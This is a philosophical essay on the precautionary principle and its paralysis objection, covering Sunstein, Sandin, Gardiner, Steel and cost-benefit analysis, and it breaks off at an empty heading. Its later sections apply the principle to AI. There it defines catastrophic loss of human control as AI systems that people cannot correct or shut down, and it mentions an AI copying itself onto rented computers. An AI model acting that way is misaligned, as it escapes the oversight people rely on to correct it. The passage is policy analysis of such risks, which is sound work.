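# Consistency and proportionality in the precautionary principle, and the AI measures they would allow

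## Precautionary principles and the charge that they forbid every option

A precautionary principle is a rule under which a serious threat can justify action before scientists have established that the threat is real. Governments apply such rules mostly to dangers to health and the environment, such as pesticides, new drugs and greenhouse gases. The idea shaped West German environmental policy in the 1970s under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and since the 1980s it has spread through international agreements. Its supporters point to cases in which officials waited too long for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which scientists proved to cause lung disease only after much of the damage could no longer be prevented.

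Few people object to "better safe than sorry", the everyday form of the precautionary principle, but it is harder to apply when no option is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) mentions antidepressants that may slightly raise the risk of breast cancer. At the time, one study had found no overall link, while another had found more cancer among heavy users. If a regulator leaves such a drug on sale, some patients may get cancer because of it. If the regulator bans it, some people with depression will go without a treatment that works for them, and untreated depression has serious dangers too.

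Suppose the regulator must avoid any action that might cause serious harm. This rule forbids both allowing the drug and banning it. Restricting the drug to severe cases would expose some patients to the cancer risk and leave others untreated, so the rule forbids that too. Doing nothing would leave the drug on sale, which the rule already forbids. This example illustrates the paralysis objection that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions also carry risks.

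### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Whether the objection applies to the principles that governments and campaigners use depends on how those principles are worded. One of the two texts quoted most often is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

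The other text is a statement that 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists agreed on in January 1998, during a three-day meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). According to the statement, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. The proponent of the activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof".

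The Rio text applies only to grave harms and only to measures that are worth their cost. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it does not require action. As the philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) observe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, provided they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their reason.

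Wingspread covers harm of any size, sets no limit on cost and calls for measures to be taken, but Turner and Hartzell found nothing in it about who pays for a precaution or how much precaution would be too much. The burden of proof is also less definite than it sounds, because how hard it is to meet depends on what the proponent has to show. Nobody can prove that a chemical is harmless in all circumstances, but many manufacturers could prove that theirs passes a fixed set of toxicity tests.

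Writers distinguish weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, from strong ones. Under a weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of a serious threat. A strong version requires precaution against any serious hazard that is scientifically plausible. Wingspread usually counts as strong, though other versions go further. In 1995 a European conference on the state of the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, then president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that the principle means preventing risky activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

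### A common structure

Around 2000, the philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson worked out a form that every precautionary principle shares, despite differences in wording. If an activity might cause a harm of a certain severity, and the evidence linking the activity to the harm meets a certain standard, then the principle requires a certain precaution. The required severity is the harm condition, and the required standard of evidence is the knowledge condition.

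Each blank allows a wide range of entries. Manson gives examples in a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, by the philosopher of science Daniel Steel, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A harm condition might be "causing irreversible damage". A demanding knowledge condition would require precedents in which the technology caused the harm, while a very undemanding one would require only that nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the technology does not cause it. The precaution could be a ban, a postponement or more research.

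Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls each filled-in sentence a "version" of the principle. One of his examples recommends a ban on any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and then recommends only that people switch to a feasible alternative if one exists. These two versions would give very different advice about the same chemical.

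The choice of remedy matters as much as the two conditions. The law professor Richard Stewart distinguishes four types of precautionary principle. Under the first, uncertainty should not preclude regulation. The second requires a safety margin, the third requires the best available technology, and the fourth imposes an outright prohibition. Sunstein adds that every regulatory tool has a corresponding precautionary principle. One such principle could require only that companies disclose an uncertain risk to the people exposed to it.

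Manson constructed a version of the precautionary principle that defeats itself, which he called the catastrophe principle. Its harm condition is catastrophe and its knowledge condition is bare possibility, so it requires the precaution whenever an activity could conceivably end in catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell compare the flaw with an objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The objection is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of prudence. In the same way, for all anyone knows, the precaution will itself lead to catastrophe in the long run. A principle that requires only bare possibility therefore also counts against every precaution it recommends.

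### Sunstein's argument

Manson's example uses an extreme knowledge condition, which a defender of the principle could decline to adopt. Sunstein criticizes a version closer to real policy. He doesn't object to the weak versions, which he thinks are sensible. He takes the strong principle to require regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. On his reading, the risk must meet a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so one person's alarm is not enough.

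1. The strong principle tells against any course of action that carries a possible risk of serious harm, and it asks for very little evidence of the risk.
2. Regulating is a course of action, so the principle applies to the regulation as well as to the activity.
3. Leaving the activity alone carries the possible risk that raised the alarm in the first place.
4. Regulating it carries possible risks too, and the evidence for them clears the same low bar.
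5. The principle therefore tells against regulating, against not regulating, and against every measure in between.

Most of Sunstein's examples show that regulations carry risks. A regulation may take away a benefit. Long testing before a drug reaches the market protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A regulation may also push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

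Regulation may also shorten some lives by making people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. The old limit of 50 parts per billion allowed, in the worst case, more than a hundred deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. One estimate is that every $7.25 million of regulatory spending leads to one death, so $200 million would lead to about 28. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that expensive treatment could force local water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

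Sunstein does not vouch for these numbers. Economists dispute the link between regulatory spending and deaths, and two of those he cites think such deaths are possible but unlikely. That does little to weaken his argument, because a precautionary principle that covers speculative risks must cover this one too.

The usual reply is that Sunstein attacks a straw man. According to Alan Randall, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument rests on the unstated assumptions that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most published wordings of the principle mention severe harm, and in the historical record of late warnings, the dangers of regulating and not regulating were usually far from equal.

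Randall's charge that the argument attacks a straw man is right about many of the texts. Sunstein himself accepts that the argument does not apply to the Rio wording. But Blackwelder's testimony comes close to the principle under attack, so that principle had at least some real defenders. The complaint about unequal risks is less convincing. A threshold principle applies in the same way however far a risk exceeds the threshold. If the dangers of a product and the dangers of banning it both exceed the threshold, the principle counts against both options, even if one danger is a hundred times the other. A regulator has to compare the two dangers to make use of the difference, and the strong wording does not require a comparison.

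### Why the problem is easy to miss

Many people feel guided by a strong principle, even if it gives no guidance. Sunstein's explanation is that they consider one danger at a time. The principle seems to give a clear answer to someone who thinks only about a nuclear accident, but someone who started with coal smoke would find the opposite answer just as clear.

He traces this narrow view to habits of mind that psychologists have studied. People feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so the harm a new drug might do weighs more with them than the cures it might bring. They tend to see nature as kind and technology as dangerous. Vivid hazards come to mind more easily than dull ones, which is why air crashes worry people more than heat waves. When an outcome frightens them, they often ignore how probable it is. They also overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere. *The Paralyzing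 Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) gives the example of the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Residents went to great lengths to avoid a small risk of being shot, and some of their precautions involved extra driving, which probably put them in more danger.

Countries are selective in a similar way. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease. Sunstein thinks this is unavoidable, since no society can be highly precautionary about every risk at once. The psychology explains why a paralysing principle could be popular, but the five steps above don't depend on it.

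### The dilemma objection

A defender could retreat to the Rio wording, which does not paralyse anyone. Critics respond with what Steel calls the dilemma objection. They argue that the weak reading is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong reading contradicts itself. Sunstein's later essay *Precautions & nature* states the second charge most briefly, saying that the strong principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". The philosopher Martin Peterson has gone further, offering a formal proof of incoherence.

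The charge that the weak version of the principle is trivial is the weaker half of the objection. Sunstein calls this version a truism, yet he also cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain. Doubts about the evidence, which tobacco companies encouraged, also delayed action on tobacco for years. Governments and companies have ignored this truism so often that it can still be of some use, but a regulator cannot use it to decide which measure to choose.

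A second problem is that fixing the strong version can turn it into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected gains and losses of each option. Sunstein concedes that an amendment could remove the paralysis, for example by having regulators weigh the risks on both sides. But the more the principle relies on such weighing, the less it differs from cost-benefit analysis.

So a repair has to reject a particular step of the paralysis argument and leave something distinctive standing. The proposals in the literature differ mainly in which step they reject:

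- Some philosophers raise the standard of evidence, and so deny that slight evidence of a risk is enough to set the principle off.
- Sandin ties each use of the principle to one salient danger. A surgeon who gives antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the possible spread of resistant bacteria does not count against it. This denies that the principle applies to the side effects of its own remedy.
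- Others appeal to the moral difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. They deny that the harms of regulating and of not regulating count in the same way.
- Stephen Gardiner confines the principle to narrow conditions, among them that the precaution is cheap and sure to avert a catastrophe; Sunstein's own later Anti-Catastrophe Principle also restricts the scope to catastrophic risks. Either way, the ordinary costs of a regulation no longer count against it.
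- Defenders of proportionality want the measure to fit the threat. They deny that every available precaution carries a risk serious enough to set the principle off, since something milder than a ban may not. Steel builds his own answer on this idea.

The dilemma also determines what any of these repairs must achieve. To avoid the charge of triviality, a repaired principle must at least sometimes require action where a rule that waits for proof would not. It must never forbid its own remedy. It must also settle how much precaution is enough, which the Wingspread text does not address and Rio's "cost-effective" only begins to answer. Sunstein suggests a rough scale for the weak version, in which weak evidence of harm might support more research, stronger evidence might support public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might support regulatory controls. This scale matches measures to the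 strength of the evidence alone. The regulator considering the antidepressant would also need to know how grave the possible harm is and what would happen to the patients who lost the drug.

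## Repairs to the principle and Steel's three-part version

The simplest repair is to require better evidence. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, propose it in response to the complaint that the principle makes regulators guard against absurdly unlikely dangers. Their example is an imaginary food additive, R&D Orange No. 17, which gives a person one chance in 10¹⁹ of developing cancer over a 70-year life. Cancer is a serious harm, and food would look almost as good without the additive. A strict principle therefore seems to require a ban, although the additive adds practically nothing to anyone's risk. Swedish fishermen similarly complained that a proposed environmental code would rule out fishing altogether.

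A legislature can set the standard of evidence in words. Under Sweden's 1985 chemicals law, officials needed a "reasonable scientific foundation" before taking precautions. Another method is a *de minimis* rule, which sets a probability below which regulators ignore a danger. A cautious regulator would set this cutoff lower than others do. The rule requires fairly little information, since the regulator only has to know whether the probability is above or below the cutoff.

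A standard of this sort deals with Manson's catastrophe principle, because nobody has evidence that an ordinary precaution will end in catastrophe, but it does not deal with Sunstein's argument. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's harms also meet the standard. This happens in the antidepressant case, because doctors know more about the dangers of untreated depression than about the drug's possible link with breast cancer. Any standard low enough to include the cancer risk therefore also includes the harm of a ban. A higher standard would end the contradiction only by excluding the cancer risk, and then the regulator would take no precaution.

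### Leaving some harms out of the count

Sandin's own later repair restricts which harms matter. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, Sandin (2004) argues that an action is precautionary only *with respect to* a particular bad outcome. The person must intend to prevent that outcome, must not think it certain or highly probable, and must have good reasons to believe that it could happen and that the action would help. A parachute is a precaution for a stunt pilot who expects to land the plane, but not for somebody about to jump from 13,000 feet. A motorcyclist who wears a helmet is taking a precaution against head injuries, even if it brings scorn from daredevil friends.

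Sandin leaves resistant bacteria out of the decision about antibiotics before surgery, but Steel sees no justification for deciding in a context that hides a plausible and significant harm. A hospital setting a policy on antibiotics ought to consider resistance. Sandin's defence is also open to Sunstein's complaint that people look at one danger at a time. Sandin may well be right about what "precaution" means, but a definition can't settle whether a regulator should take the precaution.

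Sandin and colleagues also argue in the principle's defence that any decision rule can give different answers when people frame a problem narrowly and then broadly. A doctor might favour antibiotics for a particular patient and oppose them as a general practice. If the paralysis came from switching between these two questions, it would affect every decision rule equally. Steel replies that the paralysis arises without the switch, because the strict principle recommends both for and against the general practice even when critics ask only about that.

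The philosophers John Weckert and Jim Moor rank moral duties instead. Most moral philosophers think that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to do them good, so causing a child to drown is worse than failing to rescue one. Duties to avert harm that one's own past conduct may cause rank between these two. If a new product might injure people and a ban would only deprive them of a benefit, this ranking favours the ban.

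Steel objects that ranking the duty not to harm above the duty to protect can count against the precaution it was meant to support, because a regulation is itself something a government does. If the regulation injures people, the government has harmed them, and the weightier duty counts against regulating. The case in favour rests on the lighter duty to protect the public.

Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, finds two more difficulties. Sometimes the duties on both sides are of the same kind. For example, the US government has a duty to cut American emissions because they contribute to climate change. But it also bears some responsibility for social conditions in which deep cuts could set off unrest, so it has the same kind of duty not to make deep cuts. The ranking also has exceptions. If a well-meaning bystander is about to set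 off a bomb by accident, and the only way to stop him is to knock him out with a rock, throwing the rock seems right even though it harms him. Somebody therefore has to judge, case by case, which duty wins, and the principle no longer gives clear instructions.

### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his repair on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Since maximin compares options instead of judging them one at a time, it does not forbid them all.

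Applying maximin to every decision, though, would be absurdly timid. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and planes sometimes crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should take the job at home.

Gardiner accepts that this advice is wrong and confines maximin to cases that meet four conditions. He takes the first three from John Rawls, the political philosopher, and adds the last himself. As Clarke reports them:

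1. Decision-makers lack information about the probabilities of the outcomes, or have reason to discount it sharply.
2. They care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin can guarantee.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that one can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic, not just theoretical possibilities.

The Chicago job example does not meet the first two conditions, because airlines' safety records are well known and the New Yorker cares a good deal about having a better job.

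Steel finds the restricted rule close to trivial. As he paraphrases it, the precaution must be certain to prevent the catastrophe and must cost very little, and even critics of precaution would accept such a measure. He also objects that the easy cases don't show what to do in the hard ones. Many decision rules that normally conflict with maximin agree with it under Gardiner's conditions, so its success there is no reason to follow it when those conditions don't hold.

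The complaint about hard cases is sound, but the charge of triviality depends on paraphrasing Gardiner's second condition as a claim about what the precaution costs. The condition actually concerns how much people value extra gains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Aldred's reading, in which the condition covers outcomes so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, an expensive precaution could qualify, and the advice to take it would not be trivial.

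Clarke's objection is harder to answer. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could give the world a secure food supply. Opponents reply that the crops won't deliver it, or that other methods would, not that they care little for food security. Gardiner treats this as a dispute about whether his second condition holds, a reading Clarke finds highly implausible. If Clarke is right, the rule gives no guidance in the sort of dispute where people most often appeal to precaution.

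Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, offers a repair that also relies on maximin. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle, proposed in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2005), covers catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators facing such risks might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. He thinks this could be one reason for aggressive measures against global warming. For other risks, *Laws of Fear*, the book that contains the proposal, recommends close attention to costs and benefits.

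Precaution thus becomes an exception for a small class of threats. The size of that class depends on what counts as assigning a probability. Clarke thinks that cases of pure uncertainty are very rare, since even generals going to war usually have a rational basis for estimating the odds of different strategies. If any rough estimate is enough to exclude a threat from the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, the principle covers almost nothing. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a way round this by grounding precaution in risk-avoidance, the idea that people should pay more attention to worse scenarios even when they can assign sharp probabilities.

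### One principle or many

*Minimax regret* is a rival to maximin among writers on precaution. It picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the example of a dying lake to show how the two rules can conflict. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but would harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. In the example, scientists hold three opinions about what will happen.

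| | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the iron is −17. Minimax regret recommends adding the iron, because that can fall short of the best available result by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. Steel concludes that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to both rules.

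Lauren Hartzell-Nichols argues in *From 'the' Precautionary Principle to Precautionary Principles* (2013) for giving up the search for a single principle and adopting distinct principles of limited scope instead. One of hers applies only to catastrophic threats. Its eight conditions specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much decision-makers must know and which precautions are appropriate.

Steel doubts that this position is stable. He argues that either these principles have something in common that makes them precautionary, which is worth describing, or the name is an empty label and the treaties that commit states to precaution make no sense. This is a fair worry about treaties, but it is less of a problem for Hartzell-Nichols, who wants people to stop talking about "the" principle. Steel also ends up with many versions, but he adds a set of constraints on all of them.

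### Steel's three parts

Those constraints come from the appeal to proportionality, which Steel thinks is the key to answering the paralysis objection but is too vague as it stands. Pointing to measures short of a ban is not enough, because a mild measure can also have side effects harmful enough for the principle to count against it. A defender of the principle needs a way to tell when side effects are that harmful.

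Steel's version of the precautionary principle is for decisions that set a short-term gain, often for an influential party, against a harm that is uncertain or distant in space or time. It has three parts.

Under the **meta-precautionary principle**, uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious environmental threats. The principle is "meta" because it governs the choice of decision rules, not the choice of policies. An official setting the limit for arsenic in drinking water cannot use it to choose among 50, 10 and 5 parts per billion, but can use it to rule out some methods of choosing. For example, it rules out a method that would keep the old limit for as long as scientists disagreed about the danger.

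Steel calls the harm condition, knowledge condition and recommended precaution together the "tripod", and he fixes none of the three in advance. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes one version that Steel favours. If there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe, this version recommends phasing the activity out or significantly restricting it. Steel also separates what the principle recommends from whether one should follow it, all things considered.

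**Proportionality.** Steel defines this as two requirements:

- *Consistency*: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that a version can consistently recommend, regulators should prefer the less costly.

Steel answers the paralysis argument by requiring consistency. Sunstein assumed that the risks of regulating would also trigger the precautionary principle. Steel has regulators check whether they do, by applying the same harm and knowledge conditions to the precaution as to the activity. Sometimes the precaution meets those conditions too, and then a version of the principle with those conditions cannot justify it. For example, if no version could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the principle could not justify the invasion.

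The meta-precautionary principle also limits how regulators apply efficiency. It forbids them to put off every measure until they know exactly which is cheapest, because that would make uncertainty a reason for delay again.

Munthe (2015) observes in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* that consistency and efficiency constrain which precautions a given version of the principle can justify, but don't determine which version to adopt. Regulators could specify the harm and knowledge conditions in countless ways that all yield proportionate measures but require very different sacrifices for safety. Steel's procedure for choosing a version begins with a safety target, but how much safety to aim for is an ethical question, which Munthe thinks Steel avoids.

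### Does the meta-precautionary principle exclude cost-benefit analysis?

Sandin and colleagues thought the Rio wording did little more than bar arguments from ignorance, which logicians already regard as fallacies. Steel turns the same idea into a rule about procedures, where it has more effect, because a procedure can delay action when knowledge is lacking even if nobody argues from ignorance.

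Steel mainly objects to relying solely on cost-benefit analysis. In a passage Manson quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he says that under cost-benefit analysis, precaution is warranted "only if it can be shown" that its expected benefits outweigh its expected costs. An expected benefit is the size of the harm averted multiplied by its probability. If scientists cannot supply the probability, nobody can show that the benefit is large enough, so the activity continues.

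Suppose a chemical might do $10 billion of damage, and a $50 million filter would prevent all of it. The filter is worth buying if the probability of the damage is above 0.5%, but experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 2%. An analyst who demands proof that the benefits exceed the costs will not recommend the filter until the experts agree, which is the paralysis Steel describes.

Another analyst might take 1% as a reasonable guess. The expected benefit is then $100 million, twice the cost, and the analyst recommends the filter today. The arithmetic allows this. Clarke's generals reason in much the same way. Cost-benefit analysis can also account for irreversible harm. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when uncertainty may shrink over time, a reversible option should be valued more highly because it keeps choices open.

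The demand for proof causes the delay, not the weighing of costs and benefits. An analyst who accepts rough probabilities always reaches an answer, and sometimes a cautious one. Steel's argument therefore excludes a rule that demands proof, but it doesn't exclude weighing costs and benefits using rough probabilities.

A defender of Steel can reply that real analysts seldom behave like the second one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists complaints that decision-makers ignore small probabilities of catastrophe, give present costs too much weight and treat guesses as measurements. These are faults in how people use the method, and Manson notes that Steel himself, when defending attempts to quantify risk, warns against condemning a method for the habits of its practitioners. Whether cost-benefit analysis leads to harmful delay in practice depends on what regulators have done.

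### The historical argument

Steel bases his case for the meta-precautionary principle on the record of environmental policy. His premise is that people should seek a corrective for any systematic pattern of serious errors of a specific type. He argues that environmental policy shows such a pattern, because long and costly delays have been common, while rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation have been relatively rare.

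Steel can draw on cases of delay like those in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2001 collection on warnings that governments were slow to heed. Asbestos is the familiar example. He also examined cases that people had named as excessive precaution. In many of them, governments had not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly narrow, did little damage and were fairly easy to reverse. One supposed excess was a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin.

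Steel also explains why the errors run in one direction. The people who profit from an activity profit soon, and they often have influence and better information. The people it might harm may live far away or in the future, and the harm is uncertain. Continual delay is therefore more likely than precaution.

The choice of cases is a weakness, because a collection of late lessons contains warnings that turned out to be right. Ignored warnings that came to nothing leave no disaster to write about, so the collection cannot show how many false alarms a more cautious government would have acted on. The harm from regulating too early is also harder to see than the harm from regulating too late. Researchers can count people with asbestos disease, but nobody can identify the patients whom a drug would have saved if a regulator had approved it. A ban may even prevent the research that would have shown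 it to be unnecessary.

Steel's review of alleged excesses partly answers this worry. Critics of regulation had an incentive to name the worst examples they could find, yet many were weak. But critics could name only the cases they could see, so the record is strong evidence that delay has done great damage and weaker evidence that harmful haste is rare.

Munthe raises a different difficulty, which is that Steel does not supply an ethical view about what risks people may impose on others. Without one, we cannot call the delays errors or say that they deserve correction. This hardly matters for asbestos, because almost any ethical view would count the delay as an error. It matters more for a technology that did serious harm but also brought large benefits.

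Steel concludes only that the corrective should move environmental policy "toward greater balance", which limits how much precaution the argument can support. In a field where regulators already err on the side of caution, the same premise would call for a corrective toward less precaution.

### Counting the same harm twice

Manson thinks Steel overcorrects. Steel's principle is meant to guide procedures, policy choices and scientific inference, and Manson fears that people applying it will count a technology's possible harms two or three times. In his example, scientists who work to precautionary standards are more likely to report that genetically modified organisms may be harmful. Their report goes to regulators whose government has told them to use a precautionary rule. The regulators then assess it with a version of the principle made specially for such organisms.

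The government's instruction does not obviously add to the count. It tells regulators what sort of rule to use, and they consider the harm only when they apply that rule. The overlap between the science and the rule is a more serious problem. Toxicologists commonly take a dose that animals tolerate and divide it by 100 to allow for what they don't know about humans. If a regulator then accepts weak evidence of harm because the effects on humans are uncertain, the same uncertainty counts twice. Scientists could prevent this by reporting how much caution their figures already include, so that regulators do not add it again.

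### Extending the principle to a new technology

Boyer, who also publishes as Thomas Boyer-Kassem, accepts much of Steel's account but finds that Steel applies it more widely than he has justified. The historical argument supports a principle for public policy on health and the environment that applies when a catastrophe could occur through a plausible mechanism. Steel's principle is broader in each respect. He does not require a catastrophe, refuses to fix a standard of evidence, and discusses both preemptive war and a person's decision to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. In *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, Boyer asks whether the principle could also cover financial crises, and warns that its demands might become too intrusive.

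Boyer thinks the gap could be closed. A driver who knows from experience that he overestimates his skill has a small historical argument for extra caution. Economic policy might have a suitable record as well, but in each case someone has to produce the record.

A new technology has no record of its own, so its critics have to argue from the history of other technologies. The history of environmental regulation applies directly to a new pesticide that might poison rivers. For a different kind of harm, critics could argue from Steel's explanation of that history, which is that delay is likely when an influential party stands to gain soon and the harm is uncertain or distant. This argument has some force for artificial intelligence, whose developers can profit long before anyone knows how serious its dangers are. But it is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely the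 politics of the new field resemble those of environmental regulation.

Some writers have already applied the principle to other fields. The philosopher Colin Klein discusses a proposal to extend it to animals that may be sentient, and he follows Steel in treating the principle as a norm about norms. He expects the resulting laws to be coarser than people would hope.

Even if the analogy is good, the delays that Steel describes give a reason to act on a plausible mechanism for catastrophe before scientists have confirmed it, but not on a harm that somebody can merely imagine. They also leave open how severe a harm short of catastrophe would have to be to justify action.

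## Setting the conditions that trigger a precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's two-step procedure for deciding how severe a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, to trigger a precaution. Regulators first choose a safety target and define the harm condition as a failure to meet it. They then choose the least demanding knowledge condition, or standard of evidence, that still lets them apply the principle consistently. Suppose the target is that no river should lose its fish. The regulator starts by requiring only very weak evidence that a pesticide could kill a river's fish, and requires stronger evidence only if equally weak evidence suggests that restricting the pesticide would also kill a river's fish.

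The knowledge condition therefore stays provisional until regulators have a precaution to test. They should still write down both conditions before they discuss remedies. Otherwise, people who already favor or oppose a ban can lower or raise the standard of evidence to get the result they want. A written record also lets everyone see what changed and why if the consistency test later forces a revision.

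### How bad the harm must be

Steel's preferred version of the principle applies when a "scientifically plausible mechanism" could lead from an activity to a catastrophe. Manson complains that Steel never defines "catastrophe". Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. He denies that a carbon tax would be an economic catastrophe, since its estimated cost is between 1% and 3.5% of world output by 2050. Most readers would agree with both judgements, but Manson points out that two easy cases do not make the concept clear. A regulator could not use them to work out how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one, for instance. "Irreversible" is also unclear. Steel seems to mean damage from which recovery takes a long time, and Manson asks how long recovery must take for the damage to count.

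Other writers are more specific about the harm that would justify a precaution. In 2005 a UNESCO commission on the ethics of science used the phrase "morally unacceptable harm", in a definition that New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces. The commission included any harm that threatens human life or health, which is broad enough to cover driving. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon sets a much higher threshold in her work on climate change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objects to policies that would leave future generations in conditions that people today could not accept for themselves, and in which justice would no longer be possible.

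Steel's remark and McKinnon's test together suggest a definition that a legislature could use. A catastrophe kills many millions of people or leaves them in conditions that nobody today would accept. Damage is irreversible if nobody could repair it within a stated period, such as a century. Any such figure is partly arbitrary, and a sharp cutoff causes trouble for options just either side of it, but people can at least debate a stated figure.

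For artificial intelligence, the harm condition should describe the result of losing human control, rather than the loss of control alone. People lose control of an AI system when it operates outside anyone's direction and nobody has a clear way to regain command of it. A program that copied itself onto a few rented computers and did little there would be out of control, but few people would suffer. One possible wording is that AI systems which people can no longer correct or shut down kill many millions of people, or permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. Hardly anyone disputes that this would be severe enough, so the argument about AI is mostly about the knowledge condition.

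### What counts as scientific uncertainty

On Steel's definition, which Boyer quotes, scientists are uncertain when they lack a model that experience has shown to be good at the particular predictions they need. Decision theorists usually speak of uncertainty when they know the possible outcomes of a choice but not their probabilities, which Steel rejects as an account of scientific uncertainty. Uncertainty in his sense comes in degrees and depends on what scientists are trying to predict. For example, airlines' safety records are a good guide to next year's crashes among existing planes, but not to those of a new kind of aircraft.

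This kind of uncertainty can remain even when someone puts a number on the danger. An expert might estimate a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but nobody has tested the reasoning behind such estimates against real outcomes, so Steel's principle can still apply.

Researchers who study loss of control do not have a well-confirmed model of it, so the danger is scientifically uncertain by Steel's definition. In a progress report, METR (2025), a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, planned to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. It also wanted to understand better how scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, relate to what the models can do in the real world. Almost any danger that someone might invent for a new technology is also scientifically uncertain, because nobody has a tested model of it either, so the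 knowledge condition has to distinguish threats from invented dangers.

### When the standard of evidence is too low

Manson's catastrophe principle, which requires a precaution whenever a catastrophe is even barely possible, makes no such separation. For all anyone knows, burning fossil fuels will end humanity, but giving them up could also do so by causing an economic collapse that leads to nuclear war and a nuclear winter. Similarly, continued AI development might lead to machines that kill everyone, but a ban might prevent the discovery of the only cure for some future plague.

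The principle could be restricted to cases where the remedy will not cause a catastrophe of its own. Manson thinks regulators would need to know this before a possible catastrophe could compel them to act. But if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out a remedy, the restricted principle would never recommend anything, because nobody can exclude every disaster that might follow from a remedy.

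Defenders of Pascal's wager face the same difficulty with a possible god who punishes people for believing out of prudence. Some reply that only traditional religions deserve consideration, but critics ask why an unfamiliar god should be any less possible than a familiar one. Regulators have a better answer, because science gives them reasons to take some dangers more seriously than others. Franklin observes in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* that safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot indulge in the strange hypotheticals that philosophers enjoy.

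The philosopher David Resnik has proposed criteria for judging whether a threat is plausible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they include coherence, explanatory power, precision, analogy and precedent. Ozone depletion, for example, met such criteria early. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how gases from spray cans and refrigerators could rise into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Known chemistry supported the steps, although nobody had yet observed the damage.

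Requiring a mechanism of this sort rules out most invented dangers of taking a precaution. For example, nobody can describe a comparable series of steps by which a ban on spray-can gases would destroy the ozone layer. The requirement does not rule out a precaution's real dangers, such as the harm to depressed patients who lose a drug, so regulators need the consistency test for those.

### When the standard is too high

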